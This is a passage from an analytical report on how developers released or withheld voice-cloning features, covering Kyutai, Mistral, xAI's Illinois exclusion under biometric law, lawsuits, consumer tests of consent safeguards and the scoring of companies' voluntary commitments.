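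Of the three developers, Kyutai provides the best evidence that concern about misuse changed a release. It announced the limit before publishing the model, gave a specific reason, and had no obvious cloning business to protect. But the principle didn't lead to a lasting policy. Nothing about consent had changed by January 2026, and Pocket TTS relies on a promise from the user instead of the earlier model's technical barrier.

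### Mistral's Voxtral TTS

Mistral said much less about its missing encoder. Liu, Tacnet and colleagues write that they are releasing the weights "to support further research and development", and don't mention that the encoder is missing. On the model's Hugging Face page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, Mistral promises "easy adaptation to new voices" but directs anyone who wants a custom voice to its own AI Studio. VentureBeat reported that Mistral was releasing "the full model weights". A developer could easily have planned a product around Voxtral's cloning and discovered only after installing the model that the encoder was missing.

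The commercial explanation is strong here because Mistral sells the withheld feature. Customers of its hosted service can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, at $0.016 per 1,000 characters of text. The announcement doesn't mention a consent recording. On the model's page, Mistral tells users they are responsible for obeying the law and avoiding misuse, but gives no reason for the missing encoder.

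Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that earlier Voxtral models had a licence that allowed commercial use. Mistral attributes the text-to-speech model's stricter licence to its 20 preset voices, some of which come from datasets that forbid commercial use. That is a sound legal reason, but Mistral chose the voices, and Kyutai's collection includes many that businesses may use freely, at least in English.

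The licence slightly complicates the commercial explanation. It already barred companies from using the free model in their products, so withholding the encoder protected fewer sales than it would have under an open licence. Withholding the encoder also affected hobbyists and anyone who would ignore the licence, including fraudsters. Mistral may therefore have had misuse in mind as well, though it hasn't said so.

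Mistral's next decision again suggests a commercial motive. It launched Voxtral 3 on 20 October 2026. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) found that this was the first Voxtral generation with no model to download, and Bartlett's *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (2026) reported the same. Eleven days after the launch, Mistral marked the older model as deprecated and recommended the new one, according to its documentation page *Voxtral TTS*. Mistral had previously withheld only the encoder but now withheld the whole model, whereas Kyutai, which had also withheld its encoder, went on to publish one. If Mistral had been worried only about cloning, it could have published Voxtral 3 with preset voices, as it had done with its March release.

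### Models released with cloning included

Other developers published complete cloning systems during the same period. The start-up Sesame released CSM under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in March 2025, the same month as MegaTTS 3. Sesame prohibited impersonation and fraud in the accompanying instructions and added a watermark that it asked developers to leave in place. Resemble AI released Chatterbox in May, also with a watermark in its output. People who ran Chatterbox themselves could skip the consent checks that Resemble AI says it required on its own service. If Kyutai's experiments are right, the watermarks in both models protect mainly against users who don't try to remove them.

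Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS in January 2026, also under Apache 2.0, with cloning from about three seconds of speech. The licence has no terms on consent. Five months later, another Alibaba team (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) wrote in *AudioCALM* that it plans to release its model, which generates speech, music and other sounds, under a research licence that bans cloning without consent. The team concedes that licence clauses alone won't stop "a determined adversary", and also wants better detection of synthetic audio. The difference suggests that the choice of licence terms depends partly on the team.

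The weakest safeguard is asking users not to misuse the model. The documentation for Coqui TTS, an open toolkit that includes several cloning models, says that users must not impersonate people without consent and "strongly" encourages them to respect others' privacy. Such a request takes the developer no effort and may inform users who hadn't thought about the issue, but it doesn't stop users who understand the issue and clone a voice without consent anyway.

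### Whether one developer's restraint reduces harm

The existence of these models supports a substitution argument. If people can download a comparable cloning model for free, a developer that withholds its own prevents little harm and still inconveniences honest users. If 1,000 people would misuse a model and 950 of them would otherwise use another one, withholding it prevents 50 cases of misuse, but if only 500 would switch, it prevents 500. No study appears to have measured how many people switch, so the argument rests on how good the substitutes are.

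Kyutai's own figures allow a fair comparison for July 2025, because the laboratory ran several models on the same 15 English and 15 French news articles. Software scored how closely each clone matched the original speaker, and Kyutai also counted how many words each model got wrong.

| Model | Weights available | Cloning in the download | Likeness, English | Words wrong, English | Likeness, French |
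|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSM | March 2025 | Yes | 82.5 | 5.47% | Not tested |
| Chatterbox | May 2025 | Yes | 70.3 | 5.47% | Not tested |
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | July 2025 | No | 77.1 | 2.82% | 78.7 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | No, hosted only | Not applicable | 57.4 | 3.1% | 63.8 |

For English, the figures favour the substitution argument. CSM had been available for almost four months and copied voices more closely than the model Kyutai was protecting. Kyutai's reasoning about its smaller model would have justified publishing the encoder of the larger one too, at least on this test. (The card for the smaller model reports a different test, so its 74.9% doesn't belong on the same scale.)

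In French, by contrast, Kyutai's model scored about 15 points above the best alternative. The only other downloadable model in the French test, Dia, scored 61.1 and got almost 15% of the words wrong. Publishing Kyutai's encoder would have given people who wanted to imitate French speakers a clearly better tool than they had. Withholding an encoder can therefore be useful in one language even when it is nearly pointless in another.

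Later comparisons are harder. Voxtral scored 0.628 for likeness on Seed-TTS, a common set of test sentences. Liu, Luo and colleagues report 0.648 for F5-TTS and 0.695 for CosyVoice 3.0, two models that anyone can download, on the English part of the same set. The teams measured likeness with different speaker verification software, so the scores don't show that those two models copied voices better. Mistral measured Voxtral, ElevenLabs v3 and ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 with the same software, and Voxtral scored higher for likeness in all nine of its languages. In Hindi it scored 0.839, against 0.707 for the better ElevenLabs model. Qwen3-TTS came out two months before Voxtral but did not support Hindi or Arabic at launch, so it could not have replaced Voxtral's cloning for speakers of those languages.

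Likeness is also only part of what makes a cloning tool useful. CSM copied English voices more closely than Kyutai's model but got nearly twice as many words wrong. Kyutai's model could also handle long texts and start speaking within a fraction of a second. People who misuse such tools often want something easy to use, and some will give up if the convenient model lacks cloning and the alternative is awkward. This supports the decision to withhold the encoder in 2025 but counts against the release of Pocket TTS. A small model that clones voices on any recent laptop removes more practical obstacles than releasing the 1.6-billion-parameter model's encoder would have.

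A second reply is that holding back could help establish a norm. When several developers publish complete models, each can truthfully say that withholding its own would change almost nothing, even though withholding all of them would change a good deal. A developer that holds back makes a joint decision to withhold slightly easier and gives others a working example to copy. Four developers used the same method within about a year, though it is unclear whether any of them was following another.

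Kyutai's reasoning about its smaller model shows how such a norm can erode. If a model is safe to publish whenever it copies voices no better than existing ones, the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone. Each new release makes the next one easier to justify. Ovadya and Whittlestone's "defector problem" arises from competition, but Kyutai reached the same result by comparing benchmark scores, with no evident commercial pressure.

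The last reply is that a developer is responsible for what it supplies, whatever others supply. A pharmacist who sells a drug to someone who plainly intends to poison a neighbour can't excuse the sale because another shop sells the drug too. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer that publishes weights doesn't know who will download them, and most users mean no harm. But this view explains why a developer might withhold an encoder without expecting the number of fraudulent calls to fall. It also makes the developer answerable for the people it turns away. Kyutai's first policy protected strangers from misuse of its model but left patients with no private way to use their own voices. Pocket TTS gave patients that option but also made voice cloning available to impostors.

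## xAI's Custom Voices: when law sets the limits of release

ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral withheld the same component from everyone who downloaded their models. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, restricts voice cloning by location. It offers the service everywhere in the United States except Illinois, which has an unusually strict law on biometric data. xAI doesn't explain the exception, but that law is the most likely reason.

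### What xAI offers

To create a voice with xAI's Custom Voices service, a customer supplies a reference sample of up to 120 seconds. xAI sets no minimum length but recommends at least 90 seconds, according to its technical documentation, *Custom Voices*, last updated on 15 October 2026. Customers can make 30 voices for free in the console, xAI's website for developers, and use them wherever xAI's preset voices work. Creating voices through the API requires an enterprise contract.

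xAI's contracts and some of its web pages now carry the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. In the launch announcement, SpaceXSI's *Custom Voices*, the company describes a two-stage check for every new voice. The speaker reads a passphrase aloud, and software transcribes it and checks the words in real time. It then runs a speaker match between the passphrase and the full recording. The company said that customers could not use an existing recording and that "you can't clone someone else's voice".

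xAI has since relaxed the first of those rules. On a later product page, xAI's *Clone your voice from 2 minutes of audio*, it invites customers to upload a recording, provided that it matches the passphrase. The sample passphrase has changed too, from "My voice is my key" to six unrelated words. If xAI picks new words for each attempt, a fraudster can't reuse an old recording, as they might with OpenAI's fixed consent sentence. But six random words don't express agreement to anything. An actor could read them without knowing that a customer was about to copy their voice.

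The announcement also recommends Custom Voices for people who have lost the ability to speak. They could not read the passphrase aloud, so they would need an exception, as they would for OpenAI's consent sentence.

It is less clear how the check works for enterprise customers. The API documentation lists only the audio file as required and has no field for a passphrase. xAI may verify those speakers another way, since it said that every voice would go through the check, or it may rely on the contract. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), business customers promise that, to the best of their knowledge, they have all the consents they need. If a recording they supplied leads to a privacy or publicity claim, they must cover xAI's losses, and the contract's general limit on damages does not apply. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also forbids "deceptively impersonating a real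 person". An enterprise customer that cloned a stranger's voice would therefore break its contract, but xAI might not find out until the stranger complained.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) covers voiceprints along with fingerprints and scans of the face, hand and eye. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it, and must get a written release from them. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and must destroy it once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

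The act doesn't define "voiceprint", and how far it applies to cloning services depends largely on whether the word includes the vectors they compute. In July 2024, Bloomberg Law's *State Privacy Laws Poised to Fight Unauthorized Voice Cloning* noted that court decisions under BIPA had not explicitly addressed cloning. In Delgado v. Meta Platforms, however, a federal court refused to end a proposed class action over voiceprints before trial, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*.

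A spoken consent statement might satisfy part of the act. Since 2024 the act has allowed the release it requires to be an electronic signature, which can be an "electronic sound" if the person intends it to sign a record. OpenAI's and Google's consent sentences come closer to this than xAI's passphrase because the speaker says that they consent. Each company would still have to give the required notice in writing.

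Another clause, which may be harder to satisfy, forbids a company to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a person's biometric identifier, with no exception for people who agree. If a court decided that a cloned voice contains a voiceprint, a company that charged for it might break the law even with a signed release. A court could also read the clause more narrowly, as a ban on selling the biometric data itself but not the audio made with it.

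xAI's safeguard, like Google's speaker match, may add to the risk. Suppose an impostor uploads a recording of an Illinois teacher and reads the passphrase in their own voice. To reject the attempt, xAI has to compute a vector from the speech of the teacher, who hasn't signed anything.

Individuals can sue under the act. A successful plaintiff receives $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher, and can recover legal fees. If a service collected voiceprints from 20,000 Illinois residents without valid releases, it could owe $20 million for negligence or $100 million for recklessness.

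The sums could once have been much larger. In Cothron v. White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that a new claim arose each time a company scanned the same person. Under that rule, a speaker who needed ten attempts to record a good sample might have had ten claims. In 2024 the legislature limited a person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. A federal appeals court applied this limit to cases already pending on 1 April 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

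The legal risk in Illinois had therefore just fallen when xAI released Custom Voices, but xAI still excluded the state. An early copy of xAI's *Custom Voices*, from about 1 May 2026, already contains the exception.

xAI's contracts help to explain why the remaining risk mattered. Its business customers give up the right to join a class action or have a jury trial, and agree to bring any dispute in Texas. The teacher in the example has no contract with xAI, so those terms would not stop a lawsuit. Leaving out Illinois reduces the number of people who could bring one, at little cost. The state has less than 4% of the US population, and xAI charges nothing extra for using a cloned voice.

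### Whether biometric law is the reason

The link between BIPA and xAI's exception is an inference, and another Illinois law could explain the exception. Orrick, a law firm that tracks state rules on AI, lists a 2024 amendment on "digital replicas", meaning computer-made versions of a real person's voice or likeness. The amendment prohibits distributing an unauthorised replica only if the distributor actually knows what the recording contains, and a company that just hosts a cloning tool will rarely know that. Tennessee's law on cloned voices can apply to toolmakers directly, yet xAI offers Custom Voices there.

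Other organisations have made similar exceptions. VentureBeat's *Meta unveils Audiobox, an AI that clones voices and generates ambient sounds* reports that Meta closed its 2023 cloning demo to people in Illinois and Texas. The reporter, not Meta, attributed this to state laws on collecting audio. It is uncertain whether Meta did the same with Seamless Expressive, its demo that translates speech while preserving the speaker's voice. Keverenge reported that Google blocks voice replication in both states.

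The Speech Accessibility Project is more explicit. It collects recordings from people with disabilities to make speech recognition software work better for them. The project is based at the University of Illinois, but its website says it cannot recruit participants from Illinois, Texas or Washington "because of their state privacy laws". It obtains informed consent and has no apparent interest in impersonating participants, so biometric law can evidently restrict even a careful organisation with a benign purpose. This makes such law a plausible explanation for xAI's exception too.

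xAI does serve Texas, even though that state's biometric law also covers voiceprints and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Two differences between the laws may explain this. Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas law, and the consent it requires need not be in writing, so xAI may think its passphrase is enough.

The companies' legal histories in Texas are also consistent with this explanation. When Meta opened the Audiobox demo in December 2023, Texas was already suing it over facial recognition, a case Meta settled the following year for $1.4 billion. Google had paid Texas a similar sum before launching voice replication. Both companies had particular reason to be careful in Texas. The state had no comparable history with xAI, which has chosen Texas law and courts for its contracts.

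### Lawsuits over cloned voices

A company that blocks Illinois customers from its cloning service can still face claims over the recordings it used for training. In May 2026, journalists, narrators and voice actors brought nine class actions under BIPA, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*. In Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), seven Illinois residents allege that ElevenLabs extracted voiceprints from their published recordings and built them into its models without asking. Their lawyers argue that the voiceprint is "the product", not just an input. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) makes a similar allegation about several models, including Voicebox and Audiobox.

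The companies may have good answers to these allegations. For example, a model trained on thousands of speakers does not obviously contain a separate voiceprint for each one. But if the plaintiffs succeed, withholding a model will not be a complete defence, because the violation would have taken place during training. The plaintiffs are suing over Voicebox even though Meta never released it. ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* reports that musicians have brought voiceprint claims against Google and the makers of the music generators Suno and Udio.

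Lehrman v. Lovo, a case in New York, concerns the sale of voice clones. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, recorded scripts for clients they met on the freelance site Fiverr. They later learned that Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech, was offering clones of their voices under invented names. The actors say the clients had assured them that the recordings were for limited purposes such as research.

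In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed the actors' trademark claims against Lovo and ruled that the clones did not infringe copyright, which protects a particular recording but not the voice in it. The judge let the actors continue with claims for breach of contract and under New York's laws on consumer protection and on the commercial use of a person's voice. At this early stage the judge was deciding which claims could proceed, and did not find that Lovo had broken the law. The ruling still matters for consent because the actors had willingly made the recordings but had not agreed to the cloning.

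The case also helps to show that xAI is avoiding the large group claims that BIPA allows. BIPA gives every speaker a fixed sum of at least $1,000 without proof of loss, so thousands of people can combine small claims into one expensive case. xAI does sell Custom Voices in New York, where a company that sells an unauthorised clone may have to pay the person it copies, but the law does not give every speaker such a fixed sum.

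### Other rules on synthetic voices

Most other laws in this area regulate the finished audio or the person who uses it.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Does it apply to the company supplying the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Passed in 2024, with these duties due to apply from 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, and disclosure of deepfakes | Yes, for the marks |
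| US ruling on AI voices in robocalls | In force since February 2024 | Prior consent from the person called | No, it applies to callers |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Permission to use a person's voice | Yes, if the tool's main purpose is unauthorised copying |
| NO FAKES bill, US Congress | Reintroduced in April 2025 | Permission to make or share a digital replica | Yes, if the product is mainly for unauthorised replicas |
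| Danish law on likeness | Passed | Consent to AI imitations of a person's face, body or voice | It mainly gives people a right to removal and compensation |

Article 50 would affect how companies release voice models more than whether they release them. A company could comply by adding a watermark and then offer cloning to anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time, so older models may not have had to meet the August deadline. Google already watermarks its speech, so Article 50 probably doesn't explain why it keeps voice replication out of Europe. European data protection law is a more likely reason, because it generally requires explicit consent before a company uses biometric data to identify someone.

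Tennessee's law leaves toolmakers a lot of room because of its wording about a tool's main purpose, even though it sounds more threatening to them. xAI could point to its passphrase check as evidence that it built Custom Voices for people copying their own voices. A company whose service had no such check would find that argument harder to make. The law may therefore encourage safeguards without specifying any, and the NO FAKES bill would extend similar pressure nationwide.

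British law gives people no specific right in their own voice. In August 2026 more than 80 performers, including Hugh Bonneville and Nicola Coughlan, backed an open letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to create one, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The campaign cites research in which 28% of British adults believed that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them. That figure measures suspicion, since people often can't tell whether a caller's voice was synthetic. A new right would help an audiobook narrator whose cloned voice appears in a shop more than a parent who receives a fraudulent call, because the caller is already breaking the law and is hard to find.

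### What geography can show

When a company withholds a feature only where it faces unusual liability, the law is the most likely reason. A principle about consent would apply equally to voices in Chicago and Detroit. The restriction also does little to protect people in Chicago because, like Google's regional blocks, it limits who can use the service, not whose voice they can submit.

The same reasoning can't explain the limits that xAI applies everywhere it operates. Its passphrase check also applies in states with no biometric law, and BIPA can't be the direct reason for a check in a service that Illinois customers can't use. xAI could have added the check because of a principle, because it feared lawsuits like Lehrman's, or because it wanted to match rivals that already required consent recordings.

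xAI offers Custom Voices only in the United States, although the voices can speak more than 25 languages. Foreign privacy laws might be the reason, but many companies launch at home first because it is simpler. The Illinois exception is better evidence that law limited the release, because xAI had to exclude one state from a market it was already serving.

Even there, the exception shows only that xAI judged the risk too high, and its lawyers may have been overcautious about an unsettled law. If a court ruled that the vectors used in cloning are not voiceprints, and xAI then opened Custom Voices in Illinois with the same passphrase check, it would be hard to argue that anything except BIPA had kept the service out.

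## Studies that compare companies' promises with their practice

Several groups have compared many companies, because the history of one release can show how a company reached a decision but not how common such decisions are. Some groups tried to clone a voice without permission and recorded what stopped them. Others scored companies' published documents against the promises those companies had made.

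### Testing the services

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six publicly available voice-cloning services. The test used a staff member's voice, and Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the researchers worked from publicly accessible audio. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, which summarises the full study, the researchers also read each company's privacy policy and asked the companies how they prevented unauthorised clones.

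| Service | What it required | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Another cloning service could generate the statement |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live, for a first clone | The testers played an old recording from a computer |
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement by the user | There was no technical check |

Only two of the six services had a technical check on consent. NBC Miami counts five services with safeguards that are easy to get past, because it includes Resemble AI. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) adds, in Resemble AI's favour, that the clone made from the replayed recording was not a "compelling" impersonation.

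Resemble AI says it required speaker verification, but this can't stop someone from replaying a recording, because the recorded voice is genuine. An unpredictable prompt like Alania-2's could prevent such replays.

Resemble AI told NBC that it had "implemented robust safeguards", but the reply NBC quotes doesn't mention the replayed recording. ElevenLabs pointed to its other safeguards. Some companies never answered Consumer Reports' questions. Among those that did, some described better protection of customers' voice data than their privacy policies promised. A company's practice can therefore be better than its published policy, but customers can't hold the company to the extra protection.

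Consumer Reports chose the six services to represent different approaches, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole industry. The sample left out the gated services that Microsoft and OpenAI sell. The test also covered only making a clone, not whether the company would later notice misuse and close the account, so it left out much of ElevenLabs' system, which relies on tracing and bans.

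An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, allows a rough comparison between a company with a published rule and one without (NPR report carried by Michigan Public, 2024). Speechify's policies prohibited cloning without consent, but the company did not seem to have a way to enforce them. PlayHT had no such policies. Both companies' tools made convincing clones, and ten months later both still relied on the user's word in Consumer Reports' test. The written rule made no visible difference, but a comparison of two companies is very little evidence.

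In 2026, law students at UCLA tested only Speechify for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which is addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. By then, Speechify was asking the person whose voice was being cloned to read a script. The students found that the software did not check the words, so a user could say anything, or upload a file instead of reading, and then tick a box. The students cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed their voice. They also cloned President Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall.

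If Consumer Reports described the 2025 procedure fully, Speechify had added a visible safeguard that did very little. The complaint was written to persuade regulators and covers one company, but its account of the script is specific enough for others to check.

Within weeks of the complaint, Speechify began rejecting consent recordings in the wrong voice. It may have planned this long before, and it made the change to its API, whereas the students tested its consumer products. Even so, fear of regulators would explain the timing at least as well as a published principle would.

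### Scoring the White House pledges

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies. A company passed an item if its own public documents as of 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the item required. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

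Four items concern the marking of synthetic media. They ask whether the company has:

- robust watermarking or other proof of origin for audio;
- the same for images and video;
- a tool that can tell whether its own systems made a piece of content;
- work under way with other firms on a common technical framework.

Companies averaged 92% on this commitment, higher than on any other, but many passed because they made no audio or visual models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

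Even a perfect score on these items reveals little about voice cloning. None of the 30 items covers whose voice a customer may copy, whether the speaker has agreed or who can get access. A company could let anyone clone any person's voice and still receive full marks if it added a watermark and a detector. Microsoft received full marks, although it gives its detector for cloned speech only to eligible customers who ask.

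The commitments may not cover most voice models. The July 2023 version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's most advanced model. A small speech model such as VibeVoice would probably fall outside both. This is another reason to doubt that the commitments explain OpenAI's decision to shrink its Voice Engine preview.

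One item, on whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, is more relevant to release decisions. Only Google and Inflection passed. Wang and colleagues credited them with building safety assessments into the process before a launch and letting the teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. Microsoft failed despite its Sensitive Uses review, perhaps because the scorers did not regard the Office of Responsible AI as a trust and safety team. Whatever the reason, a company with an influential review can fail this item, even though the item seems designed to identify such reviews.

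The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. Two researchers scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item separately, and they agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Two people who each passed 53% of the combinations at random would agree about half the time:

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

The scorers agreed much more often than chance would predict, but they initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers. The whole team then settled these by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and have published every score with its reasons so that others can challenge it.

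A failed item means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and some companies had good reasons not to disclose details, particularly about how they protect unreleased models from theft. A company could also pass an item by describing a safeguard that an outside tester would find useless, because the team used only the companies' own documents. For example, a company might earn credit in this kind of study for saying that speakers must read a script, but the UCLA students tried the script and found that it did not work.

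The companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign already worked in ways that matched the commitments. Commitments and industry bodies may instead have improved behaviour. The researchers could not tell which explanation is right because they did not score the companies before the pledges, or score any company that never signed.

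### The Elections Accord and self-written case studies

In February 2024, technology companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and ElevenLabs signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord covers imitations of candidates' voices, so it is more relevant to voice cloning than the White House pledges are.

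The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, set out to assess every signatory's progress on both agreements. It collected what companies had published and then asked them for statements. On 18 December 2024, for example, it asked Amazon's press office to respond by 16 January. This method gives companies a chance to correct the record and may bring out measures they had not publicised. But it also relies on press officers, whose job is to present the company well, and it does not test the companies' products.

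The timing makes it hard to attribute any particular safeguard to the accord. ElevenLabs introduced its no-go voice list in the month it signed, but that was also only weeks after the Biden robocall. A study that counted the list as progress under the accord would be right that ElevenLabs added a safeguard but might be wrong about why. A fairer test would look for measures that signatories took and similar companies outside the accord did not, especially in countries that had not just had a scandal.

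In 2023 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, news organisations and campaign groups, published a framework of responsible practices for synthetic media. Its supporters included OpenAI and Respeecher, a company that clones voices for film and other media. Supporting organisations later wrote case studies about applying the framework.

Members wrote these case studies about themselves, so they chose which decision to describe and what to leave out. A company is unlikely to volunteer a launch in which it ignored the framework. The case studies are still useful because they can include the reasoning behind a decision, which neither Consumer Reports nor Wang and colleagues could observe. They would be much stronger evidence if someone outside the company chose the case and could read the internal documents.

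### What researchers promise in their papers

Many speech models first appear in research papers, where the developers can say how they intend to prevent misuse. Julia Barnett's *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (2023) is a systematic review of 884 papers on generating speech and music. About 65% of the papers mentioned possible benefits, while fewer than 10% discussed possible harms. Hutiri and colleagues cite the review as evidence that researchers in the field rarely consider negative consequences.

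Barnett counted what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team could withhold its model because of worries about fraud and never mention them in a technical paper, or it could add a paragraph about fraud and still publish everything. Three papers from 2026 all discuss misuse, but some commit their developers to more than others.

Saygili and colleagues, who developed the Turkish system Alania-2, give the most detail. They admit the gaps in their controls and plan to add a watermark and a live check on quick clones. They say the service labels every response as AI-generated, but the label is in the response's headers, which are data sent alongside the audio. Software can therefore read the label, but it isn't available to a person who hears the clip over the telephone.

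Saygili and colleagues also keep Alania-2's weights private, which prevents users from avoiding these controls. They don't present this as a safeguard, and they mention it in a paragraph on training data, before they discuss cloning. The company sells access to Alania-2 but has openly released a much smaller model, Antalia-2 Mini, which speaks in one voice and can't clone others. This choice is consistent with concern about impersonation, but equally with a plan to give away the simplest product and charge for the rest.

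For *AudioCALM*, Liu and colleagues rely on their research licence, which forbids surveillance, harassment, fraud and cloning without consent. They plan to release the weights and the code for running the model, and the model can copy a voice from a three-second sample. They say the paper creates "no new voice-cloning targets" because its test voices come from public datasets. That is reasonable for the experiments, but it doesn't apply to the voices that users will copy after the release.

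The paper follows the rules of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that asks authors about the wider effects of their work and about safeguards for risky models. Such questions would make an update of Barnett's count harder to interpret. If the share of papers discussing harm had risen since 2023, conference requirements might explain the increase, and developers' release decisions might not have changed.

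Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) promise the least in *RSE-TTS*. They write that deployment "should require appropriate consent and authorization" for reference recordings, and that any public release should respect the licences and privacy requirements of the underlying data. They don't say whether their company, VoxNexus, will release the model, who will check consent or what would count as appropriate. Probably only an unlawful release would clearly break this advice. The model and its decoder have only 129 million parameters in total, so an ordinary computer could probably run them if VoxNexus published the weights.

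These three papers are only examples, so they can't show how common each approach is. They do show why counting ethics statements is a poor way to measure restraint. Saygili and colleagues disclose the most weaknesses but also describe the most controls. A reader who counted admitted risks would rank their service below one whose developers had written nothing.

### An experiment on a code of ethics

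In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a written code of ethics changes decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical problem. They told one group to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, compared its answers with a control group's, and observed no effect.

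Unlike the surveys, this design can isolate the effect of the text, because only one group was asked to use the code. But the study was small enough to miss a modest effect. If the 168 participants had split evenly and about half the control group had answered yes to a yes-or-no scenario, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points. It would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten on that question, although combining the answers to all 11 scenarios would help.

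The result also may not apply to a company deciding whether to release a voice model, because the participants answered alone, about imaginary cases, and nobody enforced the code. A mandatory review like Microsoft's could affect a release even if reading the rules changed nobody's mind, because it has different people make the decision.

Principles could also have less effect inside a company than they had in the experiment. Participants lost nothing by choosing the ethical answer, whereas a product manager who delays a launch may lose sales or a bonus. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that publishing values and circulating them among staff will achieve much, but it did not test a review that can stop a product.

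### A comparison that could isolate the effect

The surveys and tests show whether safeguards exist, but rarely why. Companies that publish principles also tend to be larger, with more lawyers, more business customers and more to lose from a scandal. Any of those differences could lead a company to add a consent check. A convincing study would have to follow similar companies, only some of which adopt a specific principle, and test all of their products before and after the adoption.

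Suppose 40 companies sell voice cloning to the public, and 20 of them publish a principle that nobody may clone a voice without the speaker's verified consent. Researchers try to clone a colleague's voice on all 40 services without the colleague taking part, once before the principle and once a year later. These are invented results:

| | Services that blocked the clone, before | After | Change |
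|---|---|---|---|
| 20 companies that published the principle | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) | +40 points |
| 20 companies that did not | 4 (20%) | 10 (50%) | +30 points |

Someone who looked only at the first group would credit the principle with 40 points. Someone who compared the two groups at the end would credit it with 20. But the second group improved by 30 points without the principle, perhaps because of a new law or a well-publicised fraud that affected everyone. The better estimate subtracts that change:

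(70 − 30) − (50 − 20) = 10 points

Ten points is only two companies out of 20, which could easily be chance. The calculation also assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the principle. That assumption fails if companies publish a principle because they have already decided to add the check. Dated launch plans from before the principle would help settle this, as would cases where something outside the companies' control determined when they adopted it, such as a parent company applying its rules to every subsidiary on the same day.

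A large company could get a clearer answer by running McNamara's experiment on its own reviewers. It could take past launch proposals, remove the outcomes, and randomly assign each one to a panel that applies either the company's principles and the law or the law alone. If the panels using the principles recommended consent checks or restricted access more often, the principles would probably explain the difference in recommendations. The company would then have to check how often product teams follow such recommendations. Microsoft, for example, should have enough past cases from its Sensitive Uses programme to try this.
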